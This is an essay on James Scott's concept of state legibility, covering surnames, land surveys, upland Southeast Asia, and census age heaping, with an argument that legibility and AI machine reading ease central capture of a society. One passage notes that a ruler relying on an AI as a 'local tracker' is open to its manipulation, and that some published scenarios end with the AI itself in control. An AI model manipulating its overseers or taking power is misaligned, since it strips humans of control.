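# Legibility of Society to the State and Its Capture from the Centre

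## What legibility means and how it could make capture easier

In political science, legibility is the degree to which a state can identify, locate and measure people, property and activity from its own records, without local help. Street addresses, surnames, land titles and tax files make a country more legible than one where the tax collector must ask the village headman who lives where. The American political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott (1936–2024) gave the word this sense in *Seeing Like a State* (1998; electronic edition 2020).

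Governments keep records to collect taxes, raise armies, pay pensions and send ambulances, and the records often outlast the governments. An invader, a coup leader or an elected strongman who takes over the ministries also gets their files, which may already show how many people there are and where they live. Central capture means gaining effective rule over a society by taking control of its central offices and systems. Scott touched on whether legibility makes capture easier, but it was never his main subject. The question has become more pressing now that software can extract facts about people from letters, speech and photographs that nobody put into standard form.

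### Names, land and trees

In *The Trouble with the View from Above*, a 2010 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Scott describes premodern officials who had only a vague idea of how many subjects they had, where those subjects moved, what they owned and how much they harvested. The size of a bushel varied from town to town, and local elites worked to keep their districts opaque because this protected them from demands from above. Because officials knew so little, they could ask for too much and set off flight or revolt, or ask for too little and leave men and grain unused.

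Scott calls something legible if a stranger can read it. Residents of Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while residents of Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several neighbouring towns have a Durham Road of their own. Everyone who lives there knows which road a neighbour means, but an ambulance dispatcher may not, so the road is Route 77 on state maps.

Personal names pose the same problem, which Scott (2009) works through with numbers in *Vernaculars Cross-Dressed as Universals*. By one claim he cites, eight given names covered nearly ninety per cent of the men in England around 1700. If eight names were spread evenly among the 1,000 men in a town, an official looking for a particular Henry would find 125 Henrys. If every man had two names that varied independently, there would be 8 × 8 = 64 combinations, with about fifteen men to each. Three names would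 give 512 combinations, with about two men to each, so the official would get the right man roughly half the time. In general, N men with k names each leave about N/8^k men to a combination, so a larger population needs more names. In a country with ten million men, three names each would leave some 19,500 men to a combination. Neighbours told men apart with additions such as John-the-Miller or John-by-the-Brook, but these did not usually outlive their bearers and meant little to people from elsewhere.

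States responded with the permanent inherited surname. A surname does little to distinguish a man within his own generation, as Scott points out, but it links him to his father and sons, and so to an inheritance and a household that officials can tax. The spread of surnames also roughly indicates how far a state's reach extended. When Florence tried in 1427 to list its inhabitants with their wealth, land and ages, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. The Tuscans understood the purpose of the exercise, and their foot-dragging was a major reason it failed.

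The cadastral survey, which mapped plots of land and recorded an owner for each, made land legible to the state, just as surnames made people legible. Under customary tenure, several families might hold different rights in one field at different seasons, which a tax roll could not record. The survey assigned each plot one owner, who owed the tax. A state could use both techniques together. In the United States, officials imposed anglicised surnames on Native Americans while issuing property deeds, as part of an effort to seize most tribal land.

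Surnames, land maps and census classes are state simplifications, standard categories or records that keep only what officials need from a more complex reality. Scott's model case is the forest. In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, foresters working for the crown reduced a wood to one figure, the revenue it could yield each year. They sorted trees into five sizes, estimated the timber in each, counted a sample plot and drew up tables for felling. They left out fodder, thatch, medicinal bark, twigs for kindling and most of the wildlife. Their successors remade the forest to suit the tables, planting a single species in straight rows, all of one age. The new forests were profitable for almost a century. After that the soil became depleted, storms and disease did more damage than in a mixed wood, and foresters spent heavily on fertilisers and pesticides to replace what they had cleared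 away.

Scott tells this story for its ending, but the successful century before it matters as much for the question of capture. A very thin record was enough to extract timber cheaply for several generations. Someone who wants to tax a population, conscript it or arrest part of it can likewise do so without most of the information a wise planner would need.

### Ruling through intermediaries and ruling through records

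A ruler without records rules indirectly. According to Scott, officials reached individuals through the local nobleman, the village headman, the imam or parish priest, the tavern keeper or the notary. These people had their own interests, and some profited handsomely as gatekeepers. Locally kept census rolls often undercounted people, acreage and harvests to reduce taxes and conscription.

Scott uses the plot of the film *Witness* to show how much an outsider depends on such people. A detective is looking for an Amish boy who saw a murder, and he has only a surname. The telephone directory is no help because the Amish do not use telephones, and when he asks around, he learns that many families share the name. He finds the boy only after an Amish woman helps him. Scott calls someone in her position a "local tracker". The broader term is "local intermediary", meaning a person whose knowledge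 or cooperation an outside ruler needs in order to find and govern people. Scott adds that an outsider who cannot independently check what the tracker tells him is open to manipulation.

Direct rule removes that dependence. An official with a register, a map and an address can find the right door on his own, and if he is transferred, his successor can do the same immediately. Records mainly add precision. Without them, a state can still burn a village or march off every man it catches, but it struggles to pick out one family and leave the neighbours alone.

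Rulers have long seen local powers as an obstacle. Jacob Levy, a political theorist at McGill University, finds a forerunner of Scott in Adam Smith, who wrote that reforming princes look at their country's constitution and notice mainly what hinders them. They then set out to weaken the nobility and strip cities and provinces of their privileges. Levy also stresses that Scott's planners respond to what they cannot know by rearranging society until they can know enough of it for their purposes, and that they often succeed.

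An intermediary who shields people from the state may also oppress them. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), gave the example of Flavius Apion, a great landlord of the sixth-century Roman Empire whose armed men beat tenants when they displeased him. The emperor Justinian wanted soldiers on the frontier, not in the pay of landlords, and worried about their effect on his justice in the countryside. In DeLong's account, Justinian's problem was that Apion also headed the imperial bureaucracy. Tenants on such an estate were largely out of the emperor's sight, but this did not make them freer. The case also complicates the idea of a periphery resisting a centre. A usurper in Constantinople would have had to reckon with Apion's hold on his estates, yet Apion already held high office in the imperial government and might have quickly come to terms with the usurper.

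### From Scott's thesis to an argument about capture

Scott's *Seeing Like a State* examines why grand schemes to improve human life, such as Soviet collective farms and Tanzania's forced villages, so often ended badly. He names four conditions that together produce the worst disasters: the administrative ordering of nature and society, which makes society legible; a "high-modernist" ideology, his phrase for excessive confidence in scientific planning from above; an authoritarian state willing to use force; and a civil society too weak to resist. On this account, legibility alone does not doom a society, and Scott grants that it has uses. He says a modern welfare state needs to locate each citizen unambiguously and to compile statistics on income, health and property.

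The argument about capture is a modified version of this one. A captor may bring the authoritarian will himself and need no utopian plan. He inherits the legibility, and perhaps a weak civil society.

Scott comes closest to the capture argument when he writes about conquest. He says in the Cato Unbound essay that for colonisers who speak another language, the unintelligible local landscape is "a nearly insurmountable obstacle to effective rule", so renaming it is an essential step. In the 1830s, for example, the British Ordnance Survey of Ireland recorded Bun na hAbhann, Gaelic for "mouth of the river", as Burnfoot. The example supports the claim that illegibility makes a conquered country hard to administer, which is what the capture argument needs. It does not support the broader claim that illegibility keeps conquerors out, because English and then British governments had by then claimed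 Ireland for centuries.

It runs in five steps.

1. Rule needs information about persons and assets. The magazine's editors, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, put Scott's thesis as the claim that states can exert power only on what they can know about. That is too strong, since terror works on strangers. Regular taxation, conscription and targeted arrest, however, do require names, places and amounts.

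2. Where a society is illegible, local intermediaries hold this information and can withhold it. A new ruler has to win them over, frighten them or replace them, district by district. Scott's later book on the hill peoples of Southeast Asia concerns places where states failed at this for a very long time.

3. Central records replace the intermediaries. The replacement is never complete, because clerks and technicians have to keep the files current, and they too can stall or walk out. But a clerk draws a salary from the office, and anyone with the same training can take over his desk. Nobody can be hired to know what a headman knows.

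4. Records serve whoever holds the office. Scott remarks that delivering disability benefits and keeping watch on political enemies call for the same kind of mapping. He also reprints the dot map of Jewish residents that Amsterdam's statistical office drew in 1941, under German occupation.

5. AI extends all this to what nobody ever recorded. Until recently a state that wanted to read its society had to standardise it first, with surnames, surveys and forms. Machine reading, the use of AI to extract facts about people from text, speech or images that nobody put into standard form, would let officials skip that stage.

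Some of these steps could be wrong even if others are right. A ruler who inherited complete files but still had to bargain with village notables would be evidence against the third step. The fourth fails wherever the files go out of date, or the staff leave and nobody else can work the system. The fifth depends on what machines can do with messy material and whether anyone can obtain enough of it.

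If the fifth step holds, it removes a protection that Scott's history takes for granted. Standardisation was slow and visible, so people had a chance to resist it. The Tuscans of 1427 knew that a man was writing down their land and their ages, and they obstructed him. French assessors levied the window and door tax by walking round a house and counting its openings, so householders built homes with fewer of them. Where there is no form to fill in, people cannot resist by delaying. A machine that had read a village's letters might work out which John lived by the brook without any official imposing a surname on him.

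However, a ruler who understands a society only through an AI system relies on it as a local tracker, and is as exposed to manipulation as the detective in *Witness* was. This is one reason some published scenarios of AI takeover end with the system itself, and no human, in control.

The argument also mostly leaves out how hard a society's central offices are to take, since it concerns ruling the society after taking them. Legibility may well make them harder to take, at least for a foreign army. Levy points out that John Locke and his revolutionary allies in seventeenth-century England wanted to build a modern state bureaucracy so that commercial wealth could pay for military power. A state that can find its taxpayers can pay for its defence. The danger from legibility is therefore easier to see in a coup, an election or a sudden collapse, where those defences do not work or do not apply,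 than in a long war between equals.

### Legibility without a single centre

Many separate bodies can each hold records on part of a society without any one of them covering all of it. Banks record incomes, parishes record baptisms, and a telephone company records addresses. Scott insists that large-scale capitalism standardises as heavily as the state does, except that a firm's simplifications have to be profitable. Levy objects that this conflates two kinds of pressure, since a high market price may tempt a farmer off the land, while the Union Army drove American Indians off theirs. His objection matters less for capture than it first seems to, because a government with soldiers can demand a firm's files. When records are dispersed, though, a new ruler has to demand them from more organisations.

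Scott uses the French railway network to illustrate what a centre adds. In the 1830s Victor Legrand, the head of the state engineering corps, proposed straight lines running from Paris to the corners of the country. According to Mitchell's *The Great Train Race* (1992), the politician Adolphe Thiers wanted parliament to build a line from the Channel to the Mediterranean first, partly to move troops. Thiers lost by 222 votes to 152, and on 11 June 1842 the deputies voted 255 to 83 for a measure that in effect authorised the "Legrand star". *French Rail Network, 1886*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, describes the result as a hub-and-spoke system with limited connectivity and notes that this structure has lasted into the present century.

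The star suited officials in Paris, who could reach any province quickly, but was much less suited to moving an army. According to Scott, it hampered the movement of troops to the frontier in the war of 1870 and was almost useless once German forces had surrounded Paris, because so much traffic between provinces ran through the capital. Mitchell agrees that the railways failed France badly that year, but also blames slow mobilisation, quarrels between civil and military authorities, and chaos at the terminals near the border. The network's shape was still a serious enough weakness that, at the end of the 1870s, the minister Charles de Freycinet designated nearly 8,000 kilometres of line to serve as a covert network of military connections.

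Mitchell cites a prewar French report that counted 62 separate railway administrations in Germany and Austria, 18 of them belonging to different states. Unlike the French network, the German lines had no single hub and no equivalent of Legrand. But there was a fair degree of agreement among their operators on track gauge, signals and station design, so one company's trains could run on another's rails.

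Records can follow the German pattern as well as the French one. If every office keeps its own files in its own way, a captor who seizes one office learns only what is in its files. If the files stay apart but share an identifier, such as a national number, that number works like a common railway gauge, and anyone who can command the separate holders can easily join the files. The American Social Security number became an identifier of this sort when businesses adopted it for their own purposes. Dispersal of this kind protects less than it appears to, and it may not last. After 1870, for example, the Prussian state bought virtually all the railway lines north of the river Main and ran them itself.

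A single hub also carries a risk for the captor, because others can deny its use. In 1870 the Germans took advantage of the French rail network's design simply by surrounding the junction at Paris, which denied it to France. Similarly, people who would rather destroy a central register than let a new ruler use it can do so if they reach it first and no copy exists elsewhere.

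## Upland Southeast Asia: peoples the state could not read

Anyone who seizes a capital will find its archives of little help in ruling people its officials never managed to count. *The Art of Not Being Governed* (Scott, 2009) tells the history of many such people, who live in the uplands stretching from the Central Highlands of Vietnam to northeastern India and including much of southwestern China. Willem van Schendel named this region Zomia. It covers about 2.5 million square kilometres at the edges of nine states and is home to about a hundred million members of minority peoples.

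In Scott's account, Zomia was for most of the past two thousand years an illegible periphery, a region that the state could not reliably observe and so found hard to tax, conscript or police. He argues, controversially, that its people made it illegible. In his view, they or their ancestors had fled the valley kingdoms to escape taxes, forced labour, slavery, war and epidemics, and the way they farmed, moved about and organised their families then kept the state from following them.

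### Why states grew on rice

Southeast Asia had plenty of land but few people. In 1600 its population density was about one-seventh of China's, so land without people was worth little to a king. Thai officials bore titles such as Kun Pan, "Lord of a Thousand Men", whereas a European duke's title named a place.

Transport limited how far away a court could collect grain and labour. Even on flat ground, a team of oxen eats as much grain as it can pull within 250 kilometres. Scott puts the reach of a precolonial court at about 300 kilometres, and then only in the dry season. Hills shortened that distance further. In 1892 a British lieutenant, C. Ainslie, crossed the eastern Shan states of Burma with a hundred military policemen and a train of mules, and averaged about 13 kilometres a day, compared with the 24 a walker could expect on dry, level ground.

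Irrigated rice suited a ruler in this position because it feeds more people per hectare than almost any other Old World crop, so thousands of households could live within a few days' march of the palace. Families were reluctant to abandon fields their ancestors had levelled, banked and channelled. Rice also grows above ground and ripens all at once. A tax collector can estimate the harvest by looking at it, and if he or an army arrives in the right week, they can take as much as they like. Since everyone in the district grows the same crop, the collector can value all the land on one scale.

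Scott separates a kingdom's total product from its "state-accessible product", the part officials could identify, count and carry away. A ruler would sacrifice the total to raise the accessible part, because subjects who prospered by hunting or by farming distant forest clearings were no use to him. Burmese district revenue reports listed rice land first. Millet, cattle, fishing and coconut palms brought in negligible revenue by comparison, which local strongmen could easily keep.

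Even on the plains, Burma's kings struggled to learn how many households a district contained, and their subjects kept leaving. Rulers across the region tattooed people to show whom they belonged to, forbade them to move, and raided for captives to replace those who left. In the late eighteenth century, captives and their descendants made up perhaps 15 to 25 per cent of the roughly two million subjects of Burma's last dynasty.

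A rice plain was nevertheless the best thing a conqueror could seize. Villagers had usually built the irrigation works, often before any state existed there, and the works often outlasted the state that taxed them. The next dynasty could therefore collect from the same fields, though it could not be sure of keeping the farmers. In the thirteenth century, people left the plain around Pagan, the Burmese capital, in large numbers until the empire collapsed. Scott suggests that the booty concentrated there had attracted the Mongols.

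### How people stayed out of reach

Scott asks readers to imagine being Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's chief minister, with orders to design a country where no state could survive. The country would be the opposite of the rice plain in almost every respect, and Scott thinks it would look much like Zomia.

Steep ground was the first obstacle to the state, because it slowed armies and made them hard to feed. One force that chased a fleeing king through thinly settled country lost many men to hunger, disease and exhaustion, because there were too few villages to feed it. A late nineteenth-century traveller in Guizhou, in southwestern China, did not see a single cart.

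Shifting cultivation made farms hard to assess. Farmers cut and burn a patch of forest, plant it for a few seasons and then clear another. They may tend sixty or more kinds of plant, which ripen at different times, and they also hunt, fish and gather. An official would have to find the field, value dozens of products and come back all year. The farmer has little invested in the plot and can leave. French officials in Laos complained that whole villages moved away when their duties, such as maintaining a nearby road, became too heavy. Where land is abundant, the sensible measure of farming is food per day of work, and Scott points out that shifting cultivation usually yields more by this measure than irrigated rice does. Lowland governments have nevertheless long regarded it as primitive.

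Some crops are also much harder to seize than others. Cassava, a starchy root from the Americas, can stay in the ground into its second or third year, so there is no granary to plunder and soldiers have to dig it up plant by plant. In the 1980s Burma's military government banned growing sweet potatoes, but peasants grew them secretly because officials could hardly find or confiscate them.

American crops, which spread through the region from the sixteenth century, also let people live higher up. The Hmong, who fled Chinese armies into what are now Laos and Thailand, sold opium and needed a staple food to grow beside it. Opium poppies thrive only above about 900 metres and hill rice generally fails above 1,000, which left a band of about 100 metres where both would grow. Maize, one of the American crops, grows alongside poppies for another 300 metres, extending the band to about 400.

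Crops that grow underground can protect a state as well as people fleeing one. Scott cites the historian William McNeill, who credited the potato with Prussia's rise in the eighteenth century. Invaders could burn grain and drive off livestock, but after they left, the peasants came back and dug up their potatoes.

Loose social organisation left outsiders without a local intermediary. A ruler who cannot deal with households one at a time needs a chief to pass on orders, deliver tribute and sometimes serve as a hostage. Among the Kachin of northern Burma, villages known as *gumlao* rejected hereditary chiefs. Some of these villages had killed or deposed their chiefs, and others were founded by families who had left a more unequal village. The British had to conquer the Kachin and Palaung country "hill by hill", as their chief commissioner put it. They also tried to create a chief among the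 more democratic Chin and paid for the feasts that would raise his standing. Many Chin then took up a new cult that rejected community feasts. When lowland officials require a headman, the Lisu of northern Thailand name somebody with no real power.

Scott suggests that some hill peoples gave up writing on purpose. Without written records, a people can change its genealogy when its alliances change, and officials have no earlier copy to check it against. Many hill peoples have legends of a script they once had and lost. In one, the Akha ate their buffalo-hide books while fleeing the valleys. The Akha also tell of a King Jabiolang, whose great crime was to introduce a yearly census. Scott sets the idea apart in a chapter numbered six and a half, and admits that the evidence for deliberate abandonment is almost entirely circumstantial.

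Only part of this is illegibility in the strict sense. An official with a perfect list of Hmong households would still have had to climb to 1,300 metres and dig up crops to collect anything. But movable fields and villages, changeable genealogies and chiefs without authority would soon have made his list wrong.

### Were they refugees?

The most detailed criticism came from Victor Lieberman, a historian of Burma whose work Scott had used heavily. In *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia* (2010), Lieberman accepts that lowland kingdoms shaped hill societies and that hill people made their own choices, but he doubts that many of them had fled. According to *Zomia reconsidered* (2010), a blog post on the dispute, he reviewed Scott's evidence, added some of his own, and found "a rather limited record of displacement and flight", except perhaps in central Vietnam.

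Several of Scott's examples of flight to the hills concern people who left China, others concern people who moved from one hill district to another, and some of the sources never mention hills. One of his best cases is the reign of the Burmese king Bò-daw-hpaya in the early nineteenth century, when crushing taxes and labour demands drove farmers off the core rice lands and into shifting cultivation. Lieberman objects that the passage does not specify that they went uphill. He also follows the anthropologist Jean Michaud in dating substantial migration of minority peoples from South China into the peninsula only to the 1860s and later. These objections are compatible with flight from the Chinese state, which Scott himself considers the main one that hill peoples were avoiding, but they make two thousand years of escape from the kingdoms of Burma and Siam much harder to support.

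Lieberman found no sign that Scott had used Burmese-language sources, and counted citations to only four of the more than 10,000 royal orders in a translated collection. This matters for Scott's arguments about the state's reach and about writing. Burma's last dynasty obtained major rice levies from Lower Burma, 700 kilometres from the capital and more than twice as far as Scott's limit on the state's reach. Scott also thinks that fewer than one person in a hundred could read in premodern societies, so a fleeing group could easily leave its few literate members behind. *Zomia reconsidered* gives Lieberman's figure for Burma in 1800 as 50 per cent. If that is anywhere near right, refugees from the Burmese lowlands of that period should have carried the alphabet with them.

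Lieberman also thinks Scott overrates manpower and underrates maritime commerce as a source of military strength. The port kingdom of Melaka, for instance, gave way to Aceh, Banten and Johor, which were also thinly populated trading states. Scott had already partly answered this objection in his book. He agrees that trade could be far more lucrative than squeezing peasants, but says that a king still needed men to hold the river or mountain pass where he levied tolls.

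Hill people also had dealings with the valleys. Wouters, who studied relations between the Ahom kingdom and the hill tribes of Northeast India, argues that the plains were too essential a resource for the hills to ignore. Scott himself says that virtually no hill group was ever self-sufficient and that most sold forest goods, cotton or opium in lowland markets, but he treats this as trade without subjection. Yet a ruler who controls the market town has some power over people he cannot count, and that power grows as they depend more on the market.

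Ecology may explain much of the rest. *Zomia reconsidered* gives Lieberman's comparison with the highlands of Borneo, where people also practised shifting cultivation and spoke many languages, although no predatory lowland state surrounded them. If the pattern appears without such a state, evading the state cannot be its general cause. Yet people on Borneo could also use these practices to evade a state. The Punan Lusong of Sarawak had begun to grow rice before 1940. When the Japanese invaded, they returned to the forest as foragers and shifting cultivators, and Scott reports that they did not resume fixed farming until 1961.

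Others object to the scale of the argument. The anthropologist Hjorleifur Jonsson, whose study of the Mien people influenced Scott, argues that the idea of Zomia defines the social reality it is supposed only to describe, because anyone who begins with a zone of refuge will interpret the people in it as refugees. Mandy Sadan, reviewing the book for Reviews in History, found it over-generalised. Scott expected criticism. In his preface he thanks Lieberman as someone likely to dissent, calls his own claims "broadly correct" and admits he may be wrong on some details. Elsewhere he says he does not deny ecological constraints but wants to stress the element of choice.

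Lieberman is more convincing than Scott on the history of migration. But Scott claims more than the capture argument needs, which is only that scattered fields, root crops and leaderless villages obstruct a ruler, whatever first led people to adopt them. Lieberman's evidence on the range of rice levies weakens that point somewhat for the lowlands, but does little to show that any court governed the high villages directly.

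### Grain, yields and the first states

The economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali tested a related claim statistically in *The Origin of the State* (2022). They argue that rulers emerged where food was easy to take, rather than wherever farming raised yields and produced a surplus, as the conventional theory holds. Farmers harvest cereals in a short season and must store them for the rest of the year, so a robber or tax collector can empty the granary. Most tropical root crops are harder to take because farmers can leave them in the ground and they rot fairly soon after harvest.

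Their first test used the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a compilation of information on more than 1,200 societies that the anthropologist George Peter Murdock began. It gives each society's main type of crop and the number of levels of political authority above the local community. In simplified form, the economists estimated

hierarchy = a + b × (cereals are the main crop) + c × (productivity of the land) + other factors.

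If surplus builds states, c should be positive. If ease of seizure does, b should be.

Simply comparing societies that grow grain with those that don't would mislead, because rulers make people grow grain. Vietnam's emperor Minh Mang, for example, used every means he had to get new rice fields planted. The economists therefore relied on soil and climate, which rulers do not choose. They took estimates of how many calories each crop could yield under local conditions, and used the gap between the best cereal and the best root crop to predict which one a society would grow. Societies whose environment favoured cereals had more levels of authority, and the productivity of the land had no similar effect.

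The economists also tested changes over time. After 1492, crops crossed the Atlantic in both directions, which changed what grew best in each place. Using data for the territories of modern countries between 1000 and 1850, they again found that hierarchy increased with the advantage of cereals over roots, not with yields as such.

These results fit Scott's account of the rice valleys, with some reservations. Soil and climate might also affect politics through disease or trade, which the method can only partly rule out. Most entries in the *Atlas* describe societies as outsiders found them in recent centuries, long after the first states arose. The economists also count maize with the cereals that favour hierarchy, while Scott regards it as an excellent grain for escaping hierarchy. Both can be right, because maize stores well but also grows on slopes that tax collectors are reluctant to climb.

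The study's bigger limitation for the question of capture is that it measures how easily food can be taken rather than how well a ruler knows his subjects, since an army can seize stored grain without knowing who stored it.

### Local tyrants

People who escape a king's rule may still be under a landlord's power. Brad DeLong's reply to Scott in Cato Unbound gives the example of Flavius Apion's tenants. One of them, Anoup, wrote to Apion after his cattle had died and he had borrowed 15 solidi, the empire's gold coins. Anoup was legally free, but in the letter he calls himself a wretched slave, recalls that his forefathers served the same house, and begs for mercy. DeLong infers that contracts counted for little on the estate.

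In 542 the emperor Justinian tried to break up landlords' private forces by threatening landlords with confiscation if they kept soldiers on private business for more than thirty days. DeLong concludes that a state cannot curb bandits or local notables if society is illegible to it. He adds that a state able to see everything may turn to terror of its own, so he answers "perhaps" and "sometimes" to the claim that local knowledge protects people.

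Zomia had powerful local groups, as Egypt had the Apion family. Strong hill groups raided weaker ones and sold captives to the valleys, and Lieberman notes that they also kept a great many for themselves. He also cites research showing that the Chin mostly fought lowland bandits and independent local lords, but flattered themselves by calling these opponents agents of the Burmese king.

DeLong was writing about freedom, but his example also weakens the second step of the capture argument, since a usurper who came to terms with Apion would have gained every tenant on the estate without reading their leases. The centre's ignorance of local conditions therefore obstructs a captor only where the local powers refuse to deal with him, or where power is so scattered that there is nobody to deal with. The *gumlao* villages came close to the second condition, but most of the world's countryside has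 had landlords a captor could try to deal with.

### The limit of 1945

Precolonial kings wanted to control the hills but could not. In a passage reproduced by HKW, a Berlin arts centre, Scott says that only the modern state has had the resources to control nonstate areas, and calls this the last great enclosure movement in Southeast Asia. Governments of every ideology took part. Communist Vietnam began a campaign to settle its "nomads" in 1954. Anti-communist Thailand crushed a Hmong rebellion in the 1960s with artillery and napalm and pressed the survivors to give up shifting cultivation. Tooker and Baird's *Introduction to the Special Forum* compares four studies of shifting cultivators in the borderlands of South, East and Southeast Asia, and finds that state control of territory had similar effects on them despite very different politics and economies.

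Some people still fled the state. In the Karen areas of eastern Burma, the army forced villagers to live beside its bases, where it registered them, issued identity cards and taxed their betel trees and cardamom bushes. In one relocation in 1998, it packed seven villages into two. The soldiers took so much food and labour that many people fled upstream to what the army called "hiding villages", which seldom had more than seven households and split again under pressure. They planted small, scattered plots of maize, cassava and sweet potatoes and gave up schooling, trade and most religious observance. Scott thinks people can live in such extremely dispersed groups only for a short time. Some of the villagers eventually walked to refugee camps across the Thai border.

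Scott warns in the preface that his argument "makes little sense for the period following the Second World War", and in some places it stops applying earlier. He attributes this to "distance-demolishing technologies": railways, all-weather roads, the telephone and telegraph, air power, helicopters "and now information technology". States also had new motives to use them. They wanted secure borders and the timber and minerals of the hills, and they moved in lowlanders who wanted land to help hold the territory. Most of the technologies on his list carry soldiers, settlers and freight, so they made the hills easier to reach without necessarily recording who lived there.

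## Measuring legibility: age reporting in censuses and the power of the state

To find out whether legibility makes states stronger, political scientists have to measure a government's knowledge of its society separately from its roads, soldiers and wealth. Governments seldom reveal how good their records are. But most take censuses, and nearly every census asks people their age.

The political scientists Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, built a measure of legibility from the ages people report in censuses. People who don't know their exact age tend to give a round number, so their census shows far more 40-year-olds than 39- or 41-year-olds. Demographers call this age heaping. Where nearly everyone knows and reports their true age, the totals change fairly smoothly from one year of age to the next, even after a baby boom.

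### The Myers index

Lee and Zhang measure heaping with an index that Robert Myers published in 1940. The index uses only the final digit of each reported age. If nobody rounded, about a tenth of ages should end in each digit from 0 to 9. The calculation has four steps.

1. Take a range of whole decades, such as ages 20 to 79, and count how many people gave an age ending in each digit.
2. Move the range up by a year, to 21 to 80, and count again. Continue until there are ten counts, the last covering ages 29 to 88.
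3. Add the ten counts together, digit by digit, and work out each digit's percentage of the grand total.
4. Find how far each percentage is from 10, ignoring plus and minus signs. Add up the ten differences and halve the sum.

If p_d is the percentage for digit d, the index is M = ½ × Σ|p_d − 10|.

The moving range corrects for mortality. There are usually more people aged 70 than 79, so in a range that starts at 20, ages ending in 0 would look over-reported even if everyone reported their age correctly. Starting the range once at each digit gives all ten digits the same advantage.

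Suppose that 20 per cent of reported ages end in 0, 20 per cent end in 5, and 7.5 per cent end in each of the other eight digits. The digits 0 and 5 are each 10 points too high and the other eight are each 2.5 points too low, so the deviations sum to 40. The index is half that sum, 20, because each wrong age would otherwise be counted twice, once at the true digit and once at the reported digit. An index of 20 therefore implies that at least a fifth of people gave a wrong age. If everyone reported an age ending in the same digit, the deviations would sum to 180 and the index would reach its maximum of 90.

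Switzerland's 2000 census scores 0.154 and France's 2006 census scores 0.315. Sierra Leone's 2004 census scores 22.07, slightly worse than the invented example. These scores are minimum estimates of misreporting, because errors can cancel out. If people in their twenties prefer odd numbers and people in their thirties prefer even ones, the index stays low even though many ages are wrong.

### Why people give round ages

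Many economic historians treat age heaping as a sign of low numeracy. Lee and Zhang think it also shows how much contact people have with the state. A government that sets ages for voting, schooling and conscription gives people a reason to know their own age. Birth certificates and identity cards help them keep track of it, and schools teach them to subtract one year from another. One woman asked her age in Morocco's 1971 census replied that "our generation was unrecorded" and could say only that she was 60 but not yet 70.

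Census takers also guess. In parts of Nepal in 1961, they sat on a hill and asked a local inhabitant about the people in the houses they could see below. Scott would call this person a local tracker, and the central files could be no more accurate than that person's memory.

Other records support this reading. Across 49 countries, Lee and Zhang found a correlation of −0.72 between the index and the share of births that parents registered, and −0.67 after removing the part of heaping that national income predicts. With the same adjustment, heaping was almost unrelated to how reliably a country's post office returned misaddressed letters, so the index probably reflects more than careless officials.

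Italy's early censuses are harder to interpret. *Rethinking age heaping* (A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari, 2022) uses the simpler Whipple index, which measures only the excess of ages ending in 0 or 5. It runs from 100, meaning no excess, to 500, meaning every age ends in 0 or 5. The invented example above would score 200. In 1871, literate Italians averaged 126 and illiterate Italians 158, so education seems to have mattered. But illiterate women in the northern countryside scored 130, almost the same as literate men in southern cities, at 129. If literacy had been the only cause, provinces would have ranged from 137 to 154, but they ranged from 105 in Belluno to 230 in Sassari.

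In the south, age heaping dropped sharply between the censuses of 1881 and 1901. It fell even among people who had already been adults in 1881, although people usually report their ages less accurately as they grow older. Their literacy had hardly changed, but the census was now run differently. Until 1881, municipalities collected and tabulated the returns without any money from Rome. Luigi Bodio, who ran the national statistical office, complained that many municipalities had made up their age tables. He also admitted that the public was right to suspect that the census served the tax authorities. In 1901, individual forms went straight to Rome, and the family form asked for the month and year of birth instead of age.

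This is a problem for using age heaping to measure numeracy, but less of one for measuring legibility, because Rome's records did improve when the central office stopped relying on municipal clerks. But it also shows that a new census form can change the heaping score without changing the state's control over the countryside.

Custom can have a similar effect. A'Hearn and colleagues note that China's censuses from 1953 to 1982 recorded ages very accurately even among illiterate villagers, probably because people remembered the zodiac animal of their birth year. In Lee and Zhang's data, China's 1982 census is one of the two best relative to a country's income. They take this as evidence of a strong state presence, but the zodiac calendar must account for some of the accuracy. The index is a reasonable guide to large differences among many countries, but it is risky for judging any single country.

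### Taxes, services and soldiers

In a 2017 article, Lee and Zhang used the index to test whether legibility helps states tax and provide services. They subtracted the score from 90 so that a higher number means greater legibility. A'Hearn and colleagues report that the study covered 120 countries and found less heaping in those with stronger rule of law, lower corruption and higher revenue.

According to Knowt's study notes on the article, *Lee, Zhang*, the tax test used 399 observations from provinces in twelve countries, including India, Brazil, Italy and Turkey. It controlled for income, distance from the capital, population density and rough terrain. When legibility was one standard deviation higher, income-tax revenue was between 0.10 and 0.32 standard deviations higher, depending on the model. Tax as a share of the province's output was only about 0.06 standard deviations higher.

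The test of public services compared up to 111 countries. More legible countries had fewer infant deaths, higher adult literacy and more children in primary school, after allowing for income, democracy and other factors. For Kenya in the 2000s, the estimates imply that a rise of one standard deviation in legibility would be associated with about 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births.

Lee and Zhang call these results suggestive rather than causal. The literacy result is the least convincing, because in their 2013 paper they had used literacy to check that the index worked, reasoning that schools teach people to calculate their ages. Good schools would therefore improve a country's legibility score as well as its literacy rate. The tax result is less affected by this problem, but a well-run province may count people accurately and collect taxes efficiently without the first causing the second.

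A change in silver refining in colonial Mexico gives better evidence of cause. Garfias and Sellars (2024), in *Fiscal legibility and state development*, argue that once a ruler can check what a district produces, he has more reason to replace its local elites with his own agents. The new patio process extracted silver with mercury, which the Spanish Crown supplied under a monopoly, so officials could judge a district's silver output. Garfias and Sellars found that direct rule then grew more in mining districts than elsewhere, and that the Crown later invested more in gathering information there. The capture argument assumes that rulers replace intermediaries in this way, though here the change began with a refining technology rather than a census or survey.

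Deliberate surveys do not always have this effect. Degrave (2024), in *The Limits of Informational Capacity*, followed Napoleon's land survey through 2,697 French cantons (small administrative districts) between 1807 and 1845. The survey was meant to make the land tax fairer. In 1817 the average rate was 16.6 per cent in the department of Cantal and 10 per cent in neighbouring Haute-Loire, and within a department some people paid as little as 2.4 per cent while others paid 50 per cent. But as surveyors covered more of a department, its land tax revenue fell. Tax collectors did not become more professional or use less coercion.

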